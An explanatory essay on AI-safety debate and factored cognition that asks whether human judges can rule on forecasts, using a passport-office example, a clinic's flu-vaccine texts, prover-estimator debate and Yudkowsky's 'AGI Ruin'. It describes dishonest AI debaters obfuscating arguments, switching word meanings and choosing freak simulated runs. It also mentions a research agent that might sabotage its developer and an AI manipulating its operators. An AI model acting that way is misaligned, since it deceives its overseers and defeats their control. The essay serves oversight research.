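# Can human judges settle the smallest claims in a decomposed plan when those claims are forecasts?

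## What a human judge is asked at the bottom of a decomposed plan

Debate and factored cognition are two 2018 proposals for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Both rely on decomposition, which means splitting a question into smaller questions whose answers together settle it, then splitting those in turn until a human can rule on each piece. The pieces form a tree with the original question at the root, and a leaf judgment is a ruling on a piece that is not split further. The judge who makes that ruling is either a person or a model trained to imitate one.

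Both methods work best on questions whose answers already exist, such as whether a proof is sound. But people also want help deciding what to do. If a plan is split far enough, many of its smallest claims are forecasts of what an office, a market or a few hundred patients will do, and nobody can check those forecasts when the judge has to rule.

### Who splits and who rules

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game between two AI agents. Both agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the agent who made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods. Developers would train the agents by having them play against copies of themselves, and after training could skip the argument and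 take the opening answer. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the researchers treat as an empirical claim.

The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it, because each agent steers towards the weakest point in the other's case. Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can settle the problems in the class P. With one well-chosen piece of evidence to check, it can settle those in NP. As judge of a debate between perfect players, it can settle those in PSPACE, which most theorists believe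 is far larger. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

Ought's 2018 talk *Factored Cognition* describes the non-profit's main project, in which people break questions into smaller ones. Each question goes to one person, who can take notes, ask sub-questions and reply. A different person answers each sub-question and sees only as much of the larger problem as the sub-question contains. If nobody spends more than about 15 minutes, all the reasoning has to pass through written questions and answers, which a machine-learning system can learn to imitate. The project's web page, also titled *Factored Cognition*, illustrates the intended scale with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 fast copies of yourself, each with 100 assistants of its own. Amplification, a related training scheme, uses a model in place of the assistants. Irving and colleagues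 arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better.

A mistaken leaf judgment does damage in both methods. In factored cognition, someone at a higher level of the plan uses it as an input and lacks the context to notice the mistake. In debate, it decides who wins, and so which behaviour training reinforces.

Recent theory has made debate more robust in other respects, but debate still depends on the judge in this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) models the human as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. Bob then either objects that her claim depends on too few of them or picks one to pursue. Suppose the claim holds if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If she is wrong, at most half do,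 so she has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she marked as supporting. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she marked as supporting, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. Over d rounds, his chance is at least one in 4 to the power d, and repeating the debate enough times brings it close to certainty. The proof shows that Bob can reach a false leaf this way, but it assumes that the judge will recognise the leaf as false.

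### The passport office

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop just because the judge feels ready to decide, since the judge might have felt ready after Bob's first answer and again after Alice's objection. Alice also can't switch to proposing Hawaii, because an agent that switches arguments has admitted defeat.

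OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the paper, describes disputes that narrow until they reach a claim "simple enough for direct judging". The later protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) ends at much the same point. Bob's line about the passport service combines two claims. The first, that the passport office advertises a two-week service, is a checkable claim, which the judge can confirm or refute now from a document, a calculation or a rule of inference. The second, on which the holiday depends, is that this traveller's passport will be in hand before the flight. This is a forecast leaf, a leaf judgment about something that has not happened yet.

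The gap between the two can be wide. The State Department's *Get Your Processing Time* gives two to three weeks for expedited processing in the United States, plus up to two weeks for the application to arrive by post and up to two more for the passport to come back. The total can therefore reach seven weeks, though travellers can pay for faster delivery. The advertised processing time rose from 3–5 weeks in January 2023 to 7–9 weeks by March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). GAO's *Passport Processing* (2025) reports that actual expedited processing averaged 2.4 weeks in May to July 2019 and 6.1 weeks in the same months of 2023, excluding time in the post. The department received nearly 2 million more applications that fiscal year than it had expected. By June 2026 it was reporting that it met its two-to-three-week commitment, according to the Congressional Research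 Service's *U.S. Passport Services* (2026).

So for a trip five weeks away, with fast post, a judge who accepted Bob's line would probably have been right in the summer of 2019 and wrong in the summer of 2023. And this is an easy forecast, because the office handles millions of applications a year and records how long they take.

### Counting primes

Another example in the same paper ends very differently. The question is how many primes there are up to some large limit, too many for the judge to count. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it, Bob chooses again, and they repeat this until the range holds a single number.

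Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She truthfully says there are four up to 8, which commits her to three between 9 and 16, where there are only two. Bob picks that half. She truthfully says there are five up to 12, which leaves two between 13 and 16. Bob picks that range, and she says there are six up to 14, which commits her to either 15 or 16 being prime. If she says 15, the judge divides it by three and Bob wins. For a range up to a million, twenty halvings are enough. The judge only adds and subtracts along the way, and any competent person would answer the last question the same way.

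Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to simulations. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, and Bob says which half is wrong. This works if each step has exactly one correct result. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the chance events so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable, and the judge finds no single step to reject. They left open how to design a natural protocol for such cases. A plan carried out in the world is much closer to the simulation with chance events than to the prime count.

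### A clinic's text messages

Ought's worked examples of decomposition begin with multiplication, where each of the smallest subproblems is simple arithmetic. Decomposing a choice involves forecasts from the start. For example, a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, introduces factored cognition with the task of investing $100,000 to do the most social good, and part of that task is predicting outcomes.

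In an invented example on a smaller scale, a general practice has 600 patients under 65 with chronic illnesses. The health service offers them a flu vaccine each autumn, and about half usually get it. An AI system proposes that the practice text all 600 in September. Deciding whether to do so involves five kinds of question.

| Kind of leaf | Question in the clinic's plan | What the judge can do now |
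|---|---|---|
| Fact on record | How many of the 600 have a mobile number on file? | Look it up |
| Calculation | If uptake rises by 3 percentage points, how many extra vaccinations is that? | Work it out: 18 |
| Forecast of a routine process | Will staff send the texts in September, and will the texts arrive? | Estimate from how such jobs usually go |
| Forecast of how people will respond | How many patients will have the vaccine because of the text, and would otherwise have skipped it? | Estimate from how other people behaved elsewhere |
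| Value judgment | Are 18 vaccinations worth the staff time and the nuisance to everyone else? | Decide what matters more |

A judge can check the fact on record and the calculation. The value judgment cannot be checked this way, because two judges can disagree without either being mistaken, but both can answer without waiting for anything to happen. Only the forecasts depend on future events.

A plan very close to this one has been tried. In *Text messaging reminders for influenza vaccine in primary care*, Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2016) recruited 156 English practices that already used texting software and asked about half of them, chosen at random, to text their at-risk patients in the autumn of 2013. Sending the texts was the routine part, but it went worse than a judge would probably have guessed. Of the 58 texting practices with usable records, six sent no texts at all, and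 the median practice texted 21% of its eligible patients. Vaccine uptake was 2.62 percentage points higher in the practices asked to text, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 5.33. In a practice of 600, that would mean about 16 extra vaccinations, though the data are compatible with anything from none to 32.

The response can also be stronger than delivery would lead a judge to expect. *Narrative Reminder Recall to Improve Pediatric Influenza Vaccination* (Williams, Kurlandsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial of 200 children in which caregivers in one group received texts with digital stories. Every text arrived, but only 7% of those caregivers watched a story. Children in the texted group were still 63% more likely to be vaccinated than those in the comparison group, which someone who knew about the 7% in advance would probably not have predicted.

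The judge of the clinic's plan therefore has evidence to go on. For example, *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) reports a test of 22 different flu-shot texts on nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients, in which every text did better than sending nothing. Applying those recorded results to these 600 patients this autumn is still a forecast.

### What makes a forecast different

Aristotle asked whether the statement "tomorrow there will be a sea-battle" is already true or false today, and logicians still disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*. The judge has the same difficulty whichever side is right, because the event hasn't happened yet and nobody can check the answer. Irving and colleagues remark that two agents cannot usefully debate even whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

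A judge asked to settle a forecast can offer a probability, but the oracle of Li and colleagues returns only yes or no. Rounding each probability to yes or no can lead a judge to approve a plan that will probably fail. If a plan needs ten independent things to go right and each has a 90% chance, a judge who says yes to all ten has approved a plan with about a 35% chance of success. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if that confidence is overstated. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and it is less obvious how such a debate should end than one about a prime number.

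Waiting for the outcome gives only limited evidence of whether a forecast was good. Someone who gives a passport a 70% chance of arriving in time has not necessarily made an error if it comes late, since events with that probability fail to happen three times in ten. A careless yes can also come true. Anyone can show immediately that calling 15 prime is a mistake, but showing that a forecaster is bad requires scoring many forecasts.

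Forecasts inside a plan are also conditional, because they concern what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. The forecasting site Metaculus handles such questions in pairs. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a separate figure for the case in which it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came about. The clinic's decision depends on the difference between uptake with the texts and uptake without them, and once the texts have gone out, nobody can observe what uptake would have been that autumn without them. Herrett and colleagues had 79 other practices for comparison, but a single clinic has none. A debate between two courses of action has the same problem, since a traveller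 who goes to Alaska never finds out how the trip to Bali would have gone.

Ought was fairly optimistic that causal reasoning, including working out the results of interventions, would break into steps that each make sense locally. Even if it does, somebody has to estimate how patients will respond, and in training a judge has to rule on that estimate before any patient has responded. Developers would then train models on such verdicts to do most of the judging. Random errors tend to average out in training, but systematic errors, which judges share or repeat, do not, so if most people overrate reminders, a faithful model of their judgment will overrate them too. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, and called this a question for experiment. The experiments have mostly tested easier questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger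 Models* (2026), for instance, covers verifiable domains, where the experimenters know the right answer.

People disagree about whether human judges can settle the smallest claims in a decomposed plan when those claims are forecasts. One view is that they can, because debaters can argue over a forecast until they disagree only about evidence a judge can weigh, such as the passport office's recent record. A more pessimistic view is that predicting consequences is the hard part of any plan, and that no way of splitting the plan ends in judgments humans can make. A third view is that judges should not rule on forecasts at all, and that developers should score the forecasts against what happens. A fourth proposal keeps the human judge but asks for a ruling on something other than the future.

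## The view that debate can bring a forecast down to evidence a judge can weigh

A judge can rule on the clinic's reminders without knowing what 600 patients will do this autumn. The judge only has to decide which of two estimates is better supported by the evidence already on file in trial reports, staffing records and last year's uptake figures. The optimistic view is that two strong debaters will find the evidence that matters and expose each other's misreadings of it. Irving and colleagues find legal argument a useful analogy, because experts there explain details to judges and juries who know nothing of the field. Courts settle forecasts in much this way when they award damages for lost future earnings.

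### Arguing over two percentage points

Suppose the forecast is that the reminder text will raise uptake by two points. Alice defends it and Bob attacks it. Alice cites the English trial, in which uptake was 2.62 points higher in the practices that Herrett and colleagues asked to text. Bob replies that the staff are busy and many texts will never go out. Alice answers that the trial's figure already reflects this, because it includes practices that sent few texts or none.

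A judge might side with Alice after her first statement, with Bob after his reply and with Alice again after hers, so the rule that only a resignation ends the debate matters here too. Developers can test whether the rule is working by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. Irving and colleagues say the method has failed on a question if the last few statements still swing the judge from one side to the other. This failure seems more likely with forecasts than with prime counts, because Bob can nearly always find another way in which this practice differs from those in the trial.

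Stating a confidence level removes some easy objections. If the judge reads the trial's confidence interval as a bell curve of plausible values, about two thirds of the curve lies above two points. If Alice says she is 95% confident of a two-point rise, Bob can show with a short calculation that the trial doesn't support that much confidence. If she says 65%, he gains nothing by pointing out that the true effect might be zero, since she has already allowed for it. The judge can check this part of the dispute by repeating the calculation.

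The rest is harder to check. The trial took place in 2013, and Bob may say that patients now get far more texts and ignore most of them. Alice may say that this practice is better organised than most. When an argument combines several considerations like these, one debater can summarise them all and the other can challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but aren't sure it works otherwise. Considerations about human behaviour often don't combine so simply. For example, a letter from the surgery might make the text redundant for some patients and more persuasive for others.

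The wording of the forecast can also be ambiguous. "Raise uptake by two points" could mean two points above last autumn, or two points above what this autumn would have been without the text. If uptake is rising anyway, Alice could defend the first meaning when Bob challenges her evidence and rely on the second when she recommends the plan. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, describes dishonest debaters switching between meanings of physics terms in this way. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob questions a copy of Alice that has seen none of the later debate. If the copy's answer conflicts with what Alice now says, he shows the judge the conflict.

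A debater may also win by arguing that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance, if it successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. In the clinic debate, she could say that the trial is compatible with anything from no effect to five points, so nobody can tell whether this practice will reach two. Bob would have to narrow that range, perhaps by citing the pharmacy test in which all 22 flu-shot texts did better than no text. That test is good evidence of some effect and weaker evidence of a two-point effect in a general practice, but evidence of some effect might be enough for the clinic because texts are cheap.

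This rule needs careful balancing. If claims of ignorance win too easily, every debate about a forecast will end with both sides agreeing that the future is uncertain. Developers would notice that, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which Bob can't win by correctly saying that Alice should have admitted ignorance.

### Checking a simulation by halving

Debaters could instead support a forecast by simulating the plan from start to finish. They can then look for a false step by repeatedly halving the simulation, the same method that settles the prime count.

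Suppose a loan has fixed interest and a fixed monthly repayment. Alice states the balance after 64 months, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Halving the disputed period six times narrows the dispute to a single month. They agree on the balance at the start of that month but not at the end, so the judge works out that month's interest and repayment.

At every stage, the debaters agree on the start of the challenged stretch but not on its end. From that start, the terms of the loan allow only one ending, so if the claimed ending is false, at least one month in the stretch must be false. Bob can therefore always choose a half that contains an error.

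### When each step involves chance

Suppose a building project depends on ten deliveries, each with an independent 20% chance of being late. Alice wants the judge to reject the project, so she presents a simulated run in which all ten are late. The probability of that is 0.2 to the power ten, or about one in ten million. In 97% of runs sampled honestly, no more than four deliveries would be late.

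Bob knows that her run is a freak, but look at what happens when he tries to prove it by halving.

| Deliveries in dispute | Chance that all of them are late |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9,765,625 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 |

The judge finally sees a single late delivery and rightly finds nothing wrong with it. The run was implausible only because of the ten delays taken together, and each split left fewer delays to consider together, which made what remained more plausible. In the loan example, a false ending guaranteed a false step, but that doesn't hold here because there is no single correct ending.

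Irving and colleagues offer partial remedies. Bob could expose this run by pointing to a quantity that develops implausibly, such as the running total of late deliveries, which should grow about once every five deliveries but here grows with every one. But a more careful Alice would make only three deliveries late and choose the three that delay everything else. Three out of ten deliveries are late in about 20% of runs, whereas those particular three are all late in fewer than 1%. Bob would need to find a quantity that reveals this, and Irving and colleagues doubt that one always exists.

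Bob could also present a run, just as plausible at every step, in which the project finishes on time. The judge would then see that a single run can't settle the question. Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice by answering her typical run with a highly unusual one. In both cases, the judge sees two plausible runs with opposite outcomes.

A third option is to write the random numbers into the question, so that each step again has only one correct result. Halving then works in theory, but Irving and colleagues think real agents probably couldn't learn to play that game, especially where small early differences grow into large ones. None of these remedies reliably favours the honest side, so the problem was still open in 2018.

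The example also favors Bob by assuming that the delays are independent. If there is a 2% chance of a port strike that would delay every delivery, the probability of ten late deliveries is at least 2%, roughly 200,000 times the first calculation's result. Whether Alice's run is a fluke would then depend on how likely a strike is, which is another forecast leaf.

### Taking the dice away from the debaters

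In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a protocol in which neither debater alone decides how chance events turn out. At each step Alice states only the probability of an event. She and Bob then each pick a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the event is treated as happening if the remainder is no larger than Alice's probability. For example, suppose Alice gives a delivery a 0.2 probability of being late. If the numbers are 0.73 and 0.64, they add to 1.37, which leaves 0.37. That is above 0.2, so the delivery is treated as arriving on time. As long as one debater picks at random, the other can't influence the result.

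If Alice wants more delays, she now has to overstate the probability of one. Suppose she says 60%. Bob stops the debate at that step, and the judge checks the figure by repeated sampling, which could mean counting late arrivals in a delivery firm's records or delays in the passport office's. So for chance processes that repeat often enough to count, the 2023 protocol answers much of the question the 2018 paper left open.

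It needs one further condition, because errors too small to detect can add up. The earlier plan, with ten independent steps at 90% each, has about a 35% chance of success. If Alice claims 93% for each step, the plan's apparent chance rises to 48%, and few judges could tell 93% from 90%. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* therefore assumes a Lipschitz condition, meaning that if every probability is off by at most some amount, the final answer is off by less than a constant K times that amount. In the ten-step plan, an error of 3 percentage points in each step produces an error of about 13.5 points in the final answer, so K has to be at least 4.5.

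The number of samples grows with the square of K and is large even when K is 1. In that case, under the published constants, the judge checks a probability to within one part in 600 and uses about 20 million samples. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, but any test that precise needs at least tens of thousands of samples. Even then, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, and developers would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result to do better.

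A more basic difficulty with forecasts is that the judge can't sample the outcome before it happens. The same paper gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and puts a 75% probability on human raters finding a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, and the question goes to raters. If close to three quarters of them see the flaw, Alice wins. That is reasonable for a question about research quality, where informed human opinion is more or less the standard. But nobody can sample how this autumn's patients will respond before the autumn. If the judge asked raters instead, the result would be the share of raters who expect the text to work.

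Brown-Cohen and his co-authors describe a model that proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired outcome. They call such problems arguably the most important for safety. Their result applies where people could have verified the whole argument given enough time to reflect. People with that much time could verify that an estimate follows from the trials, but not that the patients will behave like those in the trials.

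### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters can't always find the flaw in an argument they know is wrong, though everything so far assumes they can. Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it does if there is no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules of debate, an argument stands if the opponent can't point out a flaw.

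Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard pieces, so both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of those claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and much of modern encryption relies on that being too hard.

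A milder version of this is easy to produce with forecasts. Suppose the evidence supports about 18 extra vaccinations and Alice claims 30. She divides the patients into 12 groups by age and illness and claims an average of 2.5 extra vaccinations per group, when the evidence supports about 1.5. Bob can see that the total is too high, but he has to pick one group, such as diabetics in their fifties, and persuade a judge that 2.5 is wrong for that group. There is probably no evidence that precise. Barnes and colleagues describe the same tactic in a counting problem, where the dishonest debater spreads a false total evenly over smaller and smaller ranges until each remaining claim is likely to be correct.

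### Paying for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate was introduced in 2025 in response to this problem. Alice, now the prover, offers subclaims. Bob, now the estimator, only has to assign them probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong, and in which direction.

At the start of the debate, Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives it a probability. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average when Bob's probability agrees more closely with her answer. Each round then works as follows.

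1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and offers subclaims that together settle the claim.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The protocol draws an answer to each subclaim at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true, which counts as 1, or false, which counts as 0.
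4. If Alice said "too low", she receives this number minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse. Bob receives the opposite of whatever she gets.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob's errors become apparent.

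Suppose Bob gives a 40% chance to the claim that the clinic's plan will raise uptake by two points. Alice says this is too low and offers two subclaims, both necessary: the staff will send the texts, and the texts, if sent, will raise uptake by two points. Bob gives these 90% and 80% and treats them as independent, which implies 72% for the original claim, so Alice gains 0.32 on average from his inconsistency. She then pursues the second subclaim and says 80% is also too low. If this is the last round, she gains 0.2 if the judge agrees with the subclaim and loses 0.8 if the judge rejects it.

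Under these rules, Alice no longer gains by obfuscating. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob says that one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can only pick one at random. It will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will be off by only ten points. If she tries the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. The general proof shows that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth on average, using only moderately more computation than she does. But his workload grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so each round can include only a few.

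### Stability, and why plans strain it

Bob could abuse these rules by casting slight doubt on everything. If many small doubts could defeat a true claim, an honest Alice would lose even though Bob was never far wrong about any subclaim. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the claim they support. A number called ρ (rho) measures stability. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most some small amount, his probability for the main claim is off by at most ρ times that amount.

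If two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. If a plan needs ten things to go right, and Bob gives each a 1% chance of failing and says that no two will fail together, the plan has a 10% chance of failing and ρ is 10. Training needs on the order of ρ to the power d debates, where d is the number of rounds, before the reward is much evidence of who is right. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

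Prover-estimator debate suits some forecasts much better than others. "Reminders raise uptake" can rest on dozens of trials, and the conclusion survives if a few turn out to be flawed, but "This project will finish by June" often rests on a series of claims that must all be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defends the stability requirement by arguing that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. That seems right, but the case for many plans is an argument of this kind. If Alice can find only unstable ways to argue for a plan, she tends to lose even when the plan is good. Developers then miss a useful answer, though they don't reward a false one.

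The theory is sounder in 2026 than it was a year earlier. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, limits changes in the overall probability of each subclaim, whereas the first used probabilities conditional on other subclaims.

### Limited computation and an uncertain world

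In the formal model of prover-estimator debate, every claim has a fixed answer, yes or no. Bob's probabilities make the method look designed for forecasts, but he uses them only because working out the answer would take too much computation. For example, a number is either prime or not, even if Bob can't do the calculation to find out.

Some of the benefit carries over to chance events in the world, because a future event can be treated as a claim whose answer nobody can work out yet. If Alice has no idea which deliveries will be late, she can't exploit Bob's estimate that each has a 20% chance of being late, just as she can't exploit his hedging about factors. Bob no longer has to prove that a particular delivery will arrive on time, which he could never do. For most of the debate, it makes little difference whether he is uncertain because a calculation is long or because the event hasn't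 happened yet.

In the last round, the reward depends on a human judgment. A careful judge can say correctly whether a number is prime, but can only give an opinion on a forecast. Suppose judges say yes to nine out of ten claims like "this text will raise uptake by two points", but only five out of ten come true. If Bob gives each claim an accurate 50%, Alice gains an average of 0.4 per claim by always saying "too low". Bob stops losing only when he raises his estimate to 90%. Training would therefore teach him to predict the judge's answers, with great precision if necessary, and would penalize him for accurately predicting what patients will do.

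Alice could restate her forecast as a claim about the evidence, such as "the published trials justify at least 65% confidence in a two-point rise." That claim arguably has an answer today, and the optimistic view depends on the smallest claims taking this form. But the reward still depends on whether the judge gets the answer right, so whoever evaluates the trials now faces the difficulty.

### What the judge has to get right

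Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, outline a safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They assume that the human judgments used in debate, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that judges actually face.

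Buhl and colleagues ask for a limit on systematic error, both in the human judgments and in the model that imitates them. They explain this assumption by imagining an impossibly thorough debate that follows every argument to its end and puts every leaf, or smallest claim, to a judge. Real debate approximates this with less work. If judges make systematic errors at the leaves, even the thorough version can give wrong answers, and improving the approximation will not fix that.

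Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with the right answers, though judges who do well in mathematics may not do well elsewhere. Where nobody knows the right answers, researchers can look for known biases but will miss any they don't know about. It is also unclear how low the error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

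Partly for this reason, they limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development and exclude value judgments. A typical task is to work out how an AI agent should store its working context, which might take a person one to three weeks. They expect people to have less systematic bias about these questions because moral and emotional reactions matter less, though people will still make reasoning errors. They also want a setting where a few mistakes do little damage, so that continued training can correct the system as it works.

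Restricting the domain doesn't remove forecasts. A copy of the system would help developers choose research directions, which depends on how experiments will turn out. But many of those experiments take hours or days, so developers tend to discover bad forecasts quickly. A clinic sends its texts once a year and can't observe what would have happened without them. The case for trusting judges is weaker for the clinic, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

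They also raise a problem that applies to experienced forecasters in any field. Some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb that people learn from many examples, and research plans may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument. Barnes and colleagues had already dropped a question about how slinkies behave, because videos showed the answer but nobody could explain it. They did not expect debate to work when a debater can only say, "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence". A practice manager who has watched ten years of reminder campaigns may be in the same position, and could be right about the patients but lose the debate to a worse forecaster with a better explanation.

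The theoretical work of 2026 improves the approximation but does not improve the judges. The corrected prover-estimator theorem takes human judgment as given, and the paper lists systematic human error as a problem for later protocols. Buhl and colleagues are tentatively optimistic that better tools and a better choice of judges will help. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get systematically wrong. If predictions of how patients will respond are among those claims, blocking them would remove from the clinic's debate the estimate that the decision depends on.

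## The view that no split of a plan yields a judgment humans can make

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI, thinks people can't check the plans for which they would most need a very capable AI. He argues this in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. The list isn't about decomposition, but if he is right about whole plans and the same is true of their pieces, human judges can't settle even the smallest claims.

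### The argument

Put together, three items on the list give this argument:

1. An AI's output has its real consequences only after passing through the world, which people understand only in part.
2. The AI is better than people in the domain where it works, so it considers options they would not think of, and they can't see everything its proposals would lead to.
3. If people could not have made a plan themselves, it relies on something they didn't know. At the very least, they didn't know that these actions would produce this result.
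4. So people can't work out all the results of the plan from their own knowledge.

Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by humans beforehand. He adds that you could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than people in the plan's domain, and that you couldn't do so even for a plan from an equally smart human who was trying to fool you.

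He is thinking of plans he calls pivotal acts, single large actions that stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is using nanomachines to find and burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful such an act would need to be. He thinks people could probably overcome the difficulties given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but a plan like this has to work the first time.

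Anyone could have thought of a clinic's text reminders, so the third step doesn't apply to them. Whatever makes the clinic's forecast hard must therefore come from the first step.

### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

Yudkowsky also imagines showing a correct design for an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know.

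An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats the gas. The gas then runs through a coil outside the house, where it loses heat and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a second coil indoors, where the pressure is low, so it evaporates and becomes very cold. A fan blows the room's air over that coil. A medieval smith could correctly check every pipe and joint against the drawing and still have no idea that the machine would cool the room. The list of parts leaves out the two facts that matter, that compressing a gas heats it and that evaporation cools.

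Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that people can't safely contain a superintelligence. He thinks people understand human minds about as poorly as the smith understands heat, and he cites optical illusions and hypnosis as signs of this. An AI could therefore influence its operators by a method they wouldn't understand even if they saw all of it. Many forecast leaves also depend on how human minds work. The clinic's plan, for example, works only if a text changes what patients do. The judge has a human mind too, and might find an argument convincing for reasons unrelated to its merits.

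### From the whole plan to its pieces

The argument's fourth step is that people can't work out the results "from their own knowledge", but debaters are there to add to what the judge knows. The traveller in the vacation debate hadn't thought about the passport but could look up the processing time once Alice mentioned it.

The smith could learn what he needs in the same way. A debater could give him a sealed tube with a tight piston and some tinder at the bottom, and let him slam the piston down. The compressed air gets hot enough to light the tinder. To show that evaporation cools, the debater could splash strong spirits on the smith's hand. The smith might still doubt that these effects are large enough to cool a room, but he would be arguing about quantities. So his failure to foresee what the machine does doesn't show that he can't judge any of the claims that explain it, though someone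 has to supply the missing facts and evidence he can test.

This works because compressed air gets hot every time, and anyone can try it without much risk. But some plans depend on facts that nobody can demonstrate in advance. Suppose an AI tells the clinic to send its texts at 6:40 in the morning, signed by the receptionist, and predicts that uptake will rise by twelve points. Bob asks why. Alice says that patients will read the text at breakfast and mention it to someone at home, and that people who have talked about a vaccination tend to go through with it. There might be good studies of the last claim, but the rest is a forecast about these patients. If Bob presses her, Alice can split the forecast into how many patients live with someone, how many will read the text at breakfast, and how many will then mention it. A survey could answer the first question, but the other two are still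 forecasts.

Alice could keep splitting, but at some point she has to cite what other people did in a similar situation, and the judge has to decide whether that situation was similar enough. For an ordinary reminder, most judges would probably accept the trial in 156 English practices as relevant. If the plan relies on a pattern in human behavior that only the AI has noticed, she may have no similar case to cite.

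The clinic could create one by texting half of its 600 patients and comparing them with the other half. The comparison would usually detect a twelve-point rise but would usually miss a two-point one. Yudkowsky's plans don't allow this. He points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice.

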